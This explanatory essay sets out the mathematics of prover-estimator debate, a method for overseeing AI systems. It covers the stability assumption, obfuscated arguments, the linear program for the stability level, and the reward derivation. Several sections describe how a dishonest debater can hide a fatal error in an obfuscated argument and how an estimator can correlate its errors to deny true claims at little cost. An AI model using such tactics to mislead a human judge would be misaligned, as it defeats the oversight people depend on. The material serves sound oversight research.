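# The stability assumption in debate-based oversight of AI

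## How a debate with probabilities works

Prover-estimator debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions correctly when people cannot check the answers directly. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits the argument for its answer into smaller claims. A second system, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. After several rounds of splitting, a person judges one small claim, and a formula uses that judgment and the probabilities to calculate each system's reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that these rewards favour correct answers under certain conditions. One of the conditions, the stability assumption, restricts the kind of argument an honest prover can rely on.

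Debate addresses a shortage of reliable feedback. Training improves an AI system by rewarding good outputs, which requires a way to recognise them. This is easy in the game of Go, where a short program can determine the winner from the final board, and fairly easy for chatbot replies, where human raters compare two answers. Long technical work is harder to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about an earlier debate protocol, uses the drafting of laws as an example. Robert Moses held no elected office, yet he wrote laws for New York State in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power without the knowledge of the legislators who passed them. If a language model drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every line to catch such phrases, and all that work would provide feedback on only one training example.

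In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a second AI system should do most of the checking. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that the judge finds more truthful and useful, so one system's gain is the other's loss. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) points out that the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, not solve the problem. For example, two systems can debate whether a Go position is a win for the first player by playing the game to its end, after which the judge checks the moves and counts the score.

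*AI safety via debate* proves that, with optimal play on both sides, a debate judge who can do only quick calculations can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need a moderate amount of computer memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. For the closely related class PSPACE/poly, *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge has to inspect only about log *n* bits of the transcript for a question *n* bits long. However, optimal play can take unlimited computing power, and much of the later work on debate tries to avoid assuming it.

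### Recursive debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

In recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims. The opponent challenges one of them, the debater splits that one, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding system defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer objects to one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check which version it runs in a minute, without understanding the rest of the code.

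A decomposition splits a claim into subclaims and gives a rule for computing the claim's truth value from theirs. Its width *q* is the number of subclaims per claim, and its depth *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim before a person judges. Any computation has a simple decomposition of width 2. The claim that all the steps are correct splits into one claim about each half of the steps, and the rule is AND, meaning that the claim is true if both subclaims are. Twenty successive splits reduce a million-step computation to single steps.

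Recursion greatly reduces how much the debaters have to write. In the earlier, non-recursive protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the first debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, the second points to one allegedly wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. This works as long as someone can write down the whole argument. But a trained system may reach an answer by shortcuts that no person can follow. If it takes *T* shortcuts, and each expands into *T* steps that a person could check, the full argument has *T*² steps, whereas a two-level recursive debate needs only about 2*T*.

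The saving depends on the opponent knowing which subclaim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had seen this happen in debates between people about physics questions. In such an argument, called an obfuscated argument, a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, and the argument is too large for anyone to find them by checking steps at random.

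Primality testing gives the clearest example. Let *x* be the product of two large random primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on that difficulty. A dishonest prover claims that *x* is prime. It splits the integers from 1 to *x* into *q* intervals and claims that each contains no factor of *x* (other than 1 and *x* itself). Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But to challenge a false claim in every round, the opponent would have to factor *x*. If the opponent guesses and picks an interval without a factor, every later claim by the prover is true, and the judge will side with the prover. If only one of the *q*^*d* smallest claims is false, an opponent that picks at random finds it about once in *q*^*d* debates.

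Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number that is hard to factor, to show why the opponent shouldn't win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. The honest debater cites a test as evidence that the number has factors, and supports the test with a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, with *X* chosen so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. The honest debater can reply only that one of these two statements must be false, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the proof. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who says that every step is very probably right, and another who insists that one step is wrong. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct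 in the dishonest one.

The two authors do not expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there is none. They worry about arguments that lack such a visible difference. Requiring the opponent to name the flaw in those arguments rewards obfuscation, but accepting a general suspicion also defeats long honest arguments.

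### The rules, round by round

Prover-estimator debate makes the prover, rather than the estimator, responsible for locating an error. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of choosing one to attack, and it may spread its doubt evenly when it has no idea where the flaw lies. The prover must then find a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. (The literature often calls the prover Alice or A and the estimator Bob or B.) The rules below are from the July 2026 version.

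The debate starts from a yes-or-no question, and the correct answer must have a proof that someone could check step by step with the help of human judgment. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator states *p*_*d*, its probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness draws yes with that probability and no otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small initial reward of *r*^(*d*+1). The reward ratio *r* is a number below 1 whose proper value depends on how stable the argument is.

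Rounds are numbered from *k* = *d* down to *k* = 0, and the stake in round *k* is *r*^*k*. The stake is smallest in the first round, grows by a factor of 1/*r* each round, and reaches 1 in round 0, where a human judges. Each round from *d* to 1 has a current claim and a probability *p*_*k* that the estimator has already given for it. In round *d*, the claim is the original question. Each of these rounds runs as follows.

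1. The prover says whether *p*_*k* is too low, about right or too high. Its statement counts as *a*_*k* = +1, 0 or −1.
2. The prover splits the current claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims: a probability for each of the 2^*q* ways in which they could come out true or false together.
4. The trusted source of randomness draws one of these combinations. The decomposition's rule turns it into a truth value for the current claim, *m*_*k* = 1 for true and 0 for false.
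5. The prover receives *r*^*k* · *a*_*k* · (*m*_*k* − *p*_*k*), and the estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round. Its marginal probability, meaning the probability of that subclaim taken alone, whatever the others turn out to be, becomes *p*_(*k*−1).

In round 0, the claim is small enough for a person to check. The prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high, and then supplies the piece of the proof that the claim is about. It must supply this piece without seeing the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor the piece to that debate, and all the pieces it might supply belong to the same proof. The person judges the piece correct (1) or incorrect (0), and that judgment replaces *m*_0 in the formula. The prover's payoff is the initial reward plus the rewards of all rounds, and the estimator's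 payoff is the negative of that sum.

Steps 3 to 5 form a consistency check. Averaged over the draws, *m*_*k* equals the probability of the current claim that follows from the estimator's distribution over the subclaims. If the estimator gave the claim a probability of 0.4 and its distribution over the subclaims then implies 0.7, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.3 · *r*^*k* on average, and one who said "too high" loses the same amount. If the distribution implies 0.4 again, the expected reward is zero whatever the prover said. Above round 0, the check only compares the estimator's statements with one another, so an estimator can be wrong for a long time without being penalized. It is penalized when it changes its position between rounds or when the person contradicts it at the end, provided the prover has named the right direction.

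*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter overview from the time of the first version, numbers the rounds in the opposite order. There *k* increases with depth and the reward ratio is larger than 2, so *r*^*k* again grows towards the human judgment. The estimator in that overview also takes the subclaims one at a time and gives each a probability that may depend on the truth of the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives a joint distribution, so the estimator can express the same opinions either way. The choice matters for the definition of stability, which first used conditional probabilities and was later corrected to use marginal ones.

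In the prime-number example, with *q* = 10 and *d* = 2, the ten intervals cover only the numbers up to the square root of *x*, where exactly one of its two prime factors lies. The intervals are chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. (With a real RSA-2048 number, splitting by ten would take about 300 rounds to reach single numbers.) The prover answers that *x* is prime. The estimator has run the Miller-Rabin test and gives *p*_2 = 0, so the prover gets no initial reward.

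In round 2 the prover says that this probability is too low and presents its ten intervals. The estimator replies that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a marginal probability of 0.9. Every combination that the random source can draw contains one false claim, so the AND rule always returns 0 and the prover gains 0 − 0 = 0. The estimator needs a joint distribution to give this answer. With ten independent probabilities of 0.9, all the claims would be true with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the prover would gain 0.35 · *r*² on average for an inconsistency unrelated to the truth.

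The prover now picks one interval, with *p*_1 = 0.9, and splits it into ten parts. The estimator gives a probability of 0.9 that none of them contains a factor, and 0.01 for each part that the factor is there. The implied probability of the current claim is again 0.9, so the expected reward is zero. In round 0 the prover faces a part with *p*_0 = 0.99. If it says "too low", it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the part contains no factor and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the estimator only needs to state its own uncertainty accurately. A prover that knew where the factor was could say "too high" about the right part and earn 0.99, but then it would not be using an obfuscated argument.

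### What the rules guarantee, and where stability comes in

Two guarantees, completeness and soundness, describe what the protocol achieves. Both take their names from the theory of proof systems.

Completeness is the guarantee that the debate is useful. If an honest prover has an argument for the correct answer that is both provable and stable, it has a minimum expected reward, no matter how the estimator plays or how much computing power the estimator has.

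Provability means that the honest prover can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim it makes, down to the smallest pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this for a distribution of questions and allow the prover to fall short on a small fraction of them. What the prover can answer depends little on how it first reached its conclusion. If it knows from a fast test that *x* is prime, for example, it can answer every question about the intervals, since none of them contains a factor. If *x* is composite, a prover that claims it is prime has made a false claim about one of the intervals and cannot tell which.

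Soundness is the safety guarantee. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator of comparable computing power that denies it reward, on average, for wrong answers. The average is over many questions and over the random draws. In a single debate, a dishonest prover may be lucky or an honest one unlucky, so one high payoff does not show that the answer was right. Comparable computing power matters because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator has no way to defend against, as Irving writes in a comment under the 2025 overview. He describes the intended case as one in which both debaters are the same model or similar ones.

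Together, the guarantees give a prover a reason to answer correctly, but they cover nothing else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can be honest and keep to its task but still disclose information in the transcript that it should have withheld.

The stability assumption says that the truth of a claim must not depend on tiny changes in the marginal probabilities of its subclaims. Debate needs this assumption for completeness but not for soundness. The interval example shows why completeness needs it. Suppose *x* is prime this time, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before: 0 for the claim that *x* is prime, 0.9 for the chosen interval, and 0.99 for the chosen part. The estimator is wrong about *x* but passes both consistency checks without penalty. The person in round 0 confirms that the part contains no factor, and the honest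 prover, which has been right throughout, earns only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. More rounds would make this reward even smaller. Under the AND rule, small doubts about many subclaims are enough to justify a low probability for the claim above them, and the estimator loses little by reporting such doubts, whether the claim is true or false.

Small doubts do not add up in this way when an argument is stable. In the pull-request case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a coding system that supplies a good range of tests. The estimator may be unsure whether any one test is sufficient evidence that the code is correct, but together the tests make it likely. An estimator that denies this must be badly wrong about some of the tests, and the prover can then pick one of those tests and collect a substantial reward. A prover with only unstable arguments lacks this protection, even when its answer is correct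 and it can answer every subclaim. A wrong answer earns the prover nothing on average against a suitable estimator, whether or not the argument for it is stable.

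## Measuring how stable an argument is

In the prime-number example, a dishonest estimator denied a true claim outright but lost only 0.01, because its error became ten times smaller in each round. The stability level, ρ, measures how vulnerable a decomposition is to this tactic. It is the largest factor by which an error in the subclaims' marginal probabilities can grow in the claim above them. For the ten intervals in the example, ρ is 10.

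### The definition

Definition 5.3 in the July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues considers an estimator that can be wrong about the subclaims. Its marginal probability of error on each subclaim is at most ε, a small number such as 0.1. The decomposition is ρ-stable if applying the rule to the estimator's answers gives the claim the wrong value with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

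In symbols, let *t* be the list of correct answers, *z* a combination of answers drawn from the estimator's joint distribution, and *M* the rule that computes the claim from its subclaims. The decomposition is ρ-stable if

P[*z*_*i* ≠ *t*_*i*] ≤ ε for every subclaim *i*  implies  P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*t*)] ≤ ρε.

A decomposition that is 4-stable is also 5-stable, so its stability level is the smallest ρ that satisfies this condition. A smaller level means a more stable argument. (The K-Lipschitz condition in a debate protocol from 2023 puts a similar limit on the growth of errors.)

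The phrase "however the errors are correlated" makes the definition demanding. Two subclaims that are each wrong with probability 0.1 may be wrong on the same occasions, on different occasions, or independently of each other. The estimator chooses the joint distribution, so it can pick whichever pattern most undermines the claim, and the definition has to hold for that pattern too.

An honest prover uses the definition to reason from an error about the claim back to an error about a subclaim. If the estimator's distribution implies a probability for the claim that is wrong by δ, then the marginal probability of at least one subclaim must be wrong by δ/ρ or more, because smaller errors in the subclaims could not produce an error of δ. An estimator that gives a true claim a probability of 0 must therefore be wrong by at least 1/ρ about some subclaim. That error may be only 0.1 when ρ = 10,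 but it is at least 0.5 when ρ = 2, which is much easier for the prover to exploit.

Even a valid proof in which every step is true can have the highest possible ρ, because ρ measures only how far doubts about the parts can add up to doubt about the whole.

### Computing the stability level

Finding ρ means finding the estimator's most damaging distribution, which standard software can do by solving a small linear program. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

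A block is any set of subclaims. A flipping block is one where reversing all its answers, while the other answers stay correct, reverses the claim. Every combination of answers that the random source can draw differs from the correct answers in exactly one block, which is empty if the combination is entirely correct. A joint distribution over the subclaims is therefore equivalent to a distribution over blocks. The most damaging distribution maximizes the total probability of flipping blocks. The only constraint is that, for each subclaim, the blocks containing it have a total probability of at most ε, because that total is the subclaim's marginal probability of being wrong.

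Dividing all these probabilities by ε gives each flipping block *B* a weight *w*_*B* and leads to the following program:

- maximize the sum of *w*_*B* over all flipping blocks *B*,
- subject to *w*_*B* ≥ 0 for every block,
- and, for each subclaim *i*, the sum of *w*_*B* over the flipping blocks that contain *i* is at most 1.

The maximum is ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in an appendix that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, derive the program from an older measure, block sensitivity, which is the largest number of non-overlapping flipping blocks. Block sensitivity allows only the weights 0 and 1, while the fractional version also allows any weight in between.

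With *q* subclaims there are up to 2^*q* − 1 blocks, or 4,095 for *q* = 12, but only the minimal flipping blocks matter, meaning those that contain no smaller flipping block. The estimator can move its weight from any larger flipping block to a minimal one inside it and do the same damage with fewer errors. For simple rules, a person can list the minimal flipping blocks by hand.

Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. The dual assigns a non-negative weight *c*_*i* to each subclaim instead of each block. It minimizes the total weight while requiring the weights inside every flipping block to add up to at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing weight into the blocks and the second as hitting every block with weight on its members. Kulkarni and Tal call weights that meet the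 dual's requirement a fractional certificate.

The dual bounds the probability that the claim flips. Whenever the claim flips, the wrong subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so the probability of a flip is at most the average total weight of the wrong subclaims. That average is the sum of each *c*_*i* times the probability that subclaim *i* is wrong, which is at most ε times the sum of the weights. The argument uses only marginal probabilities, so it holds however the errors are correlated.

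Any permitted weights on blocks describe an actual strategy for the estimator, and their sum is a lower bound on ρ. The sum of any permitted weights on subclaims is an upper bound. If weights from the two programs have the same sum, that sum is ρ, and someone assessing the argument doesn't need to run a solver.

The same method shows that ρ lies between 1 and *q* unless the rule is constant. A rule that is not constant has at least one flipping block, and a weight of 1 on that block alone satisfies every limit, so ρ is at least 1. In the debate, this corresponds to the estimator assigning probability ε to all the answers in that block being wrong together, which flips the claim with probability ε. The upper bound comes from giving every subclaim a weight of 1. Each flipping block has at least one member, so the requirement holds, and the weights add up to *q*. A constant rule has ρ = 0, since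 no error can flip the claim, but it makes the subclaims irrelevant.

Every useful argument therefore has a level between 1 and its width, so the practical question is how large that level is, not whether the argument is stable.

### Proofs, majorities and single alternatives

Suppose a proof needs all ten of its steps, and all ten are true. The rule is AND, so one wrong step would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The minimal flipping blocks are the ten single steps. Each can have a weight of 1, so ρ is at least 10, and it can't exceed the width, which is also 10. An estimator reaches this limit if its probabilities assume that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Those probabilities are consistent with each other, even though they make each step 90% likely to be true and the conclusion certainly false. Because every step is in fact true,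 an honest prover that challenges one finds an error of only 0.1.

An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument, so we cannot tell from these probabilities whether the proof contains a wrong step.

An argument that can survive some errors in its evidence is more stable. Suppose a claim needs more than half of 12 pieces of evidence to hold, and 8 do. If one of the eight is wrong, seven remain and the claim stands. If two are wrong, six remain and the claim fails, so the minimal flipping blocks are the 28 pairs among the eight. The estimator can split the eight pieces into four separate pairs and give each pair a weight of 1, for a total of 4. A weight of ½ on each of the eight pieces satisfies the dual and also adds up to 4, so ρ = 4. An estimator that gives this claim a probability of 0 must therefore give at least one of the eight pieces a probability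 of 0.75 or less. Errors about the four pieces that do not hold could not justify that estimate, because they could only strengthen the case for the claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with an example about drug studies, which also has a stability level of 4. The twelve pieces of evidence could be twelve such studies, eight of which hold up. The 2025 version of their paper compares stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see how much the conclusion changes. With eight good studies out of twelve, the conclusion still holds without any one of them. Unlike this test, the stability level also covers errors that affect several studies at once.

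For a true claim under this kind of rule, ρ is the number of pieces that hold divided by the number of errors needed to flip the claim. The level changes quickly near the cutoff:

| Pieces of 12 that hold | Errors needed to flip the claim | ρ | Smallest possible value of the estimator's largest error, if it gives the claim a probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
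| 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |

A unanimous majority has a level near 2 whatever its size. If 101 pieces of evidence all hold, 51 errors flip the claim, so ρ is 101/51, or about 1.98. Adding more evidence of the same kind does not lower the level, because an estimator can always suppose that just over half of the pieces fail together. A bare majority is much worse. If only seven of twelve pieces hold, each of the seven is indispensable, like a step in a seven-step proof.

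A claim that needs only one true subclaim is at the stable end of the scale. Suppose someone claims that a program has a bug and lists ten places where it might be, exactly one of which contains a bug. The subclaims are combined with OR, so the claim is true if at least one of them is. An estimator can get the claim wrong only by being equally wrong about the place that contains the bug, so ρ = 1. If several of the places contain bugs, ρ is still 1, because the estimator would have to be wrong about all of them at once.

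The opposite claim, that none of the ten places contains a bug, has a level of 10 when it is true. A single error about any place reverses it. So the two answers to the same question can need arguments that differ greatly in stability. A prover that has to show that something is absent faces the same difficulty as one with a long proof, while a prover that has found an example does not.

Two bounds from the theory of Boolean functions give a quick estimate of ρ. Kulkarni and Tal record that the level is at least the number of separate flipping blocks and at most the certificate complexity, the smallest number of correct answers that settle the claim regardless of the rest. In the example with 8 of 12 pieces, four separate pairs give a lower limit of 4, and seven pieces that hold settle the claim, so the upper limit is 7. One correct answer settles a claim with a true alternative, so the level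 for that claim is 1.

The level is harder to use than these examples suggest, because the designer of a debate usually doesn't know which subclaims are true. A cautious designer can use the highest level that the rule can have for any combination of correct answers. For "more than half of 12" this is 7, which occurs when a bare majority of the subclaims are true. The designer can also choose a lower level and accept that the guarantee covers only honest provers whose arguments stay within it. With a limit of 4, an honest prover would need at least eight true subclaims out of twelve, although the rule requires only seven.

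Much of the instability near the cutoff comes from the cutoff itself. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) states the linear program for rules that return any number between 0 and 1. Each block then counts in proportion to how much it changes the result. If the rule returns the fraction of the evidence that holds, its level is 1 in this version, since an error of ε on every piece moves the fraction by at most ε. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume a rule that returns true or false, so a designer would have to check the proofs again before switching to such a score.

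### Arguments with several levels

A real debate splits claims more than once, and the stability factors multiply across levels. Suppose that each of the smallest claims has a marginal error of at most ε. If every decomposition is ρ-stable, each claim one level up is wrong with probability at most ρε. The definition applies again at the next level, even if these errors are correlated in complicated ways, and gives a bound of ρ²ε. After *d* levels the error is at most ρ^*d* · ε. Kulkarni and Tal list the corresponding result for Boolean functions, that the fractional block sensitivity of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their fractional block sensitivities.

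If a claim is decomposed through three levels, with 12 pieces each time, 8 of which hold, there are 12³ = 1,728 smallest claims, but errors grow by a factor of at most 4³ = 64. An estimator that consistently assigns probabilities across the levels, and gives the original claim probability 0, must be wrong by at least 1/64 about one of the smallest claims. If the original claim instead needed all 1,728 to be true, that error could be as small as 1/1,728.

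Splitting a long proof differently does not make it more stable. A proof with a million steps can be halved about 20 times, with a level of 2 in each round, or divided into ten parts 6 times, with a level of 10 in each round. Errors grow by a factor of about a million in both cases, because the proof still needs every step. A designer who looks only at the level of a single round could wrongly conclude that halving is much more stable.

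Extra evidence inside a proof makes it more stable. Suppose a claim needs two steps, and each step needs at least two of its three tests to succeed. When all three tests in each set succeed, the AND rule has a level of 2 and each set of tests has a level of 3/2. Together they give a level of 3, compared with 6 for a claim that needs all six tests. This is why majority voting is used to gain stability.

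Beth Barnes, who helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, described a similar requirement in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview. She wrote that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which debater is dishonest as it moves through the tree of claims. The product of the levels is one measure of this, showing how small the estimator's error may have become by the time a person judges a claim.

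### The 2025 definition and its correction

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had a stricter definition that turned out to be wrong for this purpose. It assumed that the estimator's conditional probability for each subclaim was within ε of the correct answer, whatever the outcomes of the earlier subclaims. It then required the probability of the claim to be within ρε of the correct answer, with ρ less than 1.

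Errors therefore had to shrink between the subclaims and the main claim. The main theorem used ρ = ½. Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview gave an example consistent with this value, in which an estimator that assigns each subclaim 90% probability should assign the main claim about 95%. Barnes read this requirement as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

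A limit on conditional probabilities is much stronger than it looks, because it also limits how often errors occur together. Suppose a claim needs at least two of three subclaims, all of which are true, and no conditional probability is wrong by more than 0.1. If the first subclaim comes out wrong, the second is still wrong with probability at most 0.1, so both are wrong at most 1% of the time. The claim comes out wrong only when two or three subclaims do, and the probabilities of those cases add up to at most 2.8%. This is well below the 10% allowed for each subclaim and easily meets the old condition.

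Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the mistake only in a footnote to the July 2026 version. The worked examples below are a reconstruction of the problem, not their account of it.

The estimator can instead correlate its errors about the same three subclaims. It assigns probability 0.05 to each of the three cases in which exactly two subclaims are wrong, and 0.85 to the case in which all three are right. Each subclaim is wrong in two of these cases, so its marginal probability of being wrong is still 0.1. But two errors flip the claim, so the claim is false with probability 0.15. This is 1.5 times the error probability of each subclaim, which matches the level that the linear program gives for this rule.

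This distribution breaks the limit on conditional probabilities. If the first subclaim is wrong, the second is wrong half the time, and if the second is then right, the third is certainly wrong. The 2025 definition did not cover such a distribution, but the debate doesn't prevent an estimator from using it. A prover that looks only at the marginal probabilities sees three errors of 0.1, just as it would if the errors were independent.

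The table below compares the two situations for several arguments. Each subclaim that could help flip the claim is wrong with probability 0.1. The middle column gives the probability of a flip if the errors are independent, which is also the worst case under the old limit on conditional probabilities. The last column gives the worst-case probability when only the marginal probabilities are limited.

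| Argument | Independent errors | Worst correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with 10 true steps | 65% | 100% |
| More than half of 12 pieces, 8 hold | 19% | 40% |
| At least 2 of 3 pieces, all hold | 2.8% | 15% |
| More than half of 12 pieces, all hold | 0.05% | 20% |
| One true alternative | 10% | 10% |

The difference between independent and correlated errors is largest for the arguments that seemed safest. When errors are independent, a claim that needs six errors to fail is very unlikely to fail, and lowering the error rate of its subclaims makes it safer still. With 8 of 12 subclaims, reducing each one's error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the claim's chance of failure from 19% to about 0.3%, well below the error rate of a single subclaim. With correlated errors, the worst-case chance of failure falls only from 40% to 4%, which is still four times the error rate of each subclaim.

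Correlated errors can arise even without a dishonest estimator. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed post, considers pieces of evidence that all depend on the same flawed assumption. Each piece has the same error rate as before, but they all fail together, so a majority vote fails as often as a single piece does. For a unanimous majority of 12, this pattern would flip the claim 10% of the time in the table's setting. The worst correlation reaches 20% because it makes only six pieces fail at once, which lets the claim flip twice as often with the same error rate per piece.

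Having the prover challenge the conditional probabilities, as the 2025 rules did, does not save the old definition. Under those rules, the random source drew an answer for each subclaim in order. The honest prover then chose the subclaim with the largest error along that sequence, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim, given the answers drawn before it, became the starting point for the next round. But the drawn sequence reveals only some of the conditional probabilities. In the example with three subclaims, all three answers are drawn as true 85% of the time, and no error along that sequence is larger than 0.1. The 2025 proof that an honest prover wins relied on small errors along the drawn sequence to apply the stability condition, but the condition requires small errors along every possible sequence.

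Passing on conditional probabilities is also unfair to an honest estimator. In the earlier example, the composite number *x* has one factor that is equally likely to be in any of ten intervals. Suppose a person judges the chosen interval in the next round, and the random source draws "no factor" for the first nine intervals. Given those answers, the tenth interval must contain the factor, so the estimator's conditional probability for the claim "no factor here" is 0. But the nine answers were drawn at random and carry no information about *x*, so the chance that the tenth interval contains the factor is still one in ten. A prover that chooses it and says "too low" gains 0.9 on average.

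The prover can exploit this even when the draw is less extreme. If it always chooses the claim that the random source has just made false, and says "too low", it gains about 0.19 per debate on average at a stake of 1, even though its answer is false and it doesn't know where the factor lies. The July 2026 rules reduce the prover's average gain to zero by passing on the marginal probability, which is 0.9 for every interval whatever the random source draws.

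Once the debate passes on marginal probabilities, stability has to be defined in terms of them too. No useful rule can then meet the old requirement that ρ be less than 1, because the estimator can always make all the errors in one flipping block happen together. An error of 10% in the subclaims can therefore always produce an error of at least 10% in the claim. The illustration with 90% and 95% fails for the same reason. If we know only that each subclaim is 90% likely, even the most stable argument supports its claim with only 90% certainty, and a unanimous majority of 12 supports it with 80%.

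The correction makes the condition harder for majorities to satisfy but excludes fewer proofs. A ten-step proof, which the 2025 definition ruled out, now has a level of 10 and can still earn an honest prover a reward. The reward ratio *r* = 1/ρ must then be 1/10, so the stakes are far smaller in the early rounds than at the end.

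## Setting the rewards so that an honest prover wins

An honest prover can earn its reward in two ways. If the estimator accepts the correct answer, the prover receives the initial reward of *r*^(*d*+1). If the estimator rejects it, the prover loses some or all of that reward and must make up the loss by catching an error later. Completeness requires that catching the error be worth at least as much as the lost reward. Stability matters here because it limits how small the estimator can make its errors before a person judges one of them.

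The prover's yes-or-no answer affects its payoff only through the initial reward. Suppose the correct answer is yes, but the estimator assigns yes a probability of 0. A prover that wrongly answers no then collects the full initial reward and can still exploit the estimator's errors in the later rounds. So the rules reward correct answers only if the estimator has a reason to state the right probability at the start. The later rounds provide that reason by penalizing false estimates.

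### The honest prover's strategy

Lemma A.5 in the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper proves completeness with a simple strategy for the prover:

- It answers the original question truthfully.
- In each round, it says "too low" if the current claim is true and "too high" if it is false. The correct probability is always 1 or 0, so any error must be in that direction.
- It splits the claim according to an argument that is both provable and stable.
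- It works out the marginal probability of each subclaim from the estimator's joint distribution, and continues with the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

The last step matters because stability guarantees only that at least one subclaim has a large error. In the example with 8 good studies out of 12, an estimator could deny the claim by assigning a probability of 0 to two of the good studies and judging the other ten exactly right. The prover would then have an error to exploit only if it picked one of the two misjudged studies, where the error is as large as possible.

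The prover needs the correct answer to every subclaim it puts forward, but not to every subclaim in the full tree. If a debate has two splits and each split produces 12 subclaims, the prover has to answer 24 of the 156 subclaims in the tree.

### Deriving the guarantee

Let *e*_*k* be the error in the estimator's probability for the current claim in round *k*. If the claim is true and the estimator gave it a probability of 0.7, the error is 0.3. The error in the estimator's first answer is *e*_*d*.

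The initial draw matches a truthful answer with probability 1 − *e*_*d*, so the initial reward averages *r*^(*d*+1) · (1 − *e*_*d*).

In each round from *d* to 1, the estimator's joint distribution over the subclaims implies a new probability for the current claim, with error *h*_*k*. If the claim is true, the estimator first gave it probability 1 − *e*_*k*, and the joint distribution now implies 1 − *h*_*k*. The prover has said "too low", so it gains *r*^*k* times the difference, which is *r*^*k* · (*e*_*k* − *h*_*k*) on average. The formula is the same for a false claim, because the prover then says "too high". The gain is negative if the implied probability is further from the truth than the original one.

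Stability puts a ceiling on *h*_*k*. The prover continues with the subclaim that has the largest error, and that error becomes *e*_(*k*−1). No subclaim has a larger error, so *h*_*k* is at most ρ · *e*_(*k*−1). The prover's expected gain in round *k* is therefore at least

*r*^*k* · (*e*_*k* − ρ · *e*_(*k*−1)).

In round 0, an honest prover supplies a correct piece of the proof and names the right direction, so it gains *e*_0 at a stake of 1.

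Setting *r* = 1/ρ makes these amounts cancel, because *r*^*k* · ρ is then equal to *r*^(*k*−1), the stake in the next round. With two splits, the prover's expected rewards are at least:

- initial reward: *r*³ − *r*³ · *e*_2
- round 2: *r*² · *e*_2 − *r* · *e*_1
- round 1: *r* · *e*_1 − *e*_0
- round 0: *e*_0

The terms in *e*_1 and *e*_0 disappear from the sum, which leaves *r*³ + (*r*² − *r*³) · *e*_2. For any number of splits, the result is

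*r*^(*d*+1) + (*r*^*d* − *r*^(*d*+1)) · *e*_*d*.

An estimator that is right about everything leaves the prover exactly *r*^(*d*+1). Compared with that, an estimator whose first answer is wrong by *e*_*d* gains at most (*r*^(*d*+1) − *r*^*d*) · *e*_*d*. This is negative whenever ρ is greater than 1, so the error costs the estimator money however it behaves afterwards. (The sum displayed in the paper's proof has two slips at the bottom level. It adds the estimator's last error to its gains instead of subtracting it, and it gives that error the index 0 where the paper's own numbering requires 1. The result is correct once both are fixed.)

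The derivation does not depend on why the estimator is wrong. If it outputs 0.5 because it cannot determine whether the answer is yes or no, it is still penalized for half the maximum error.

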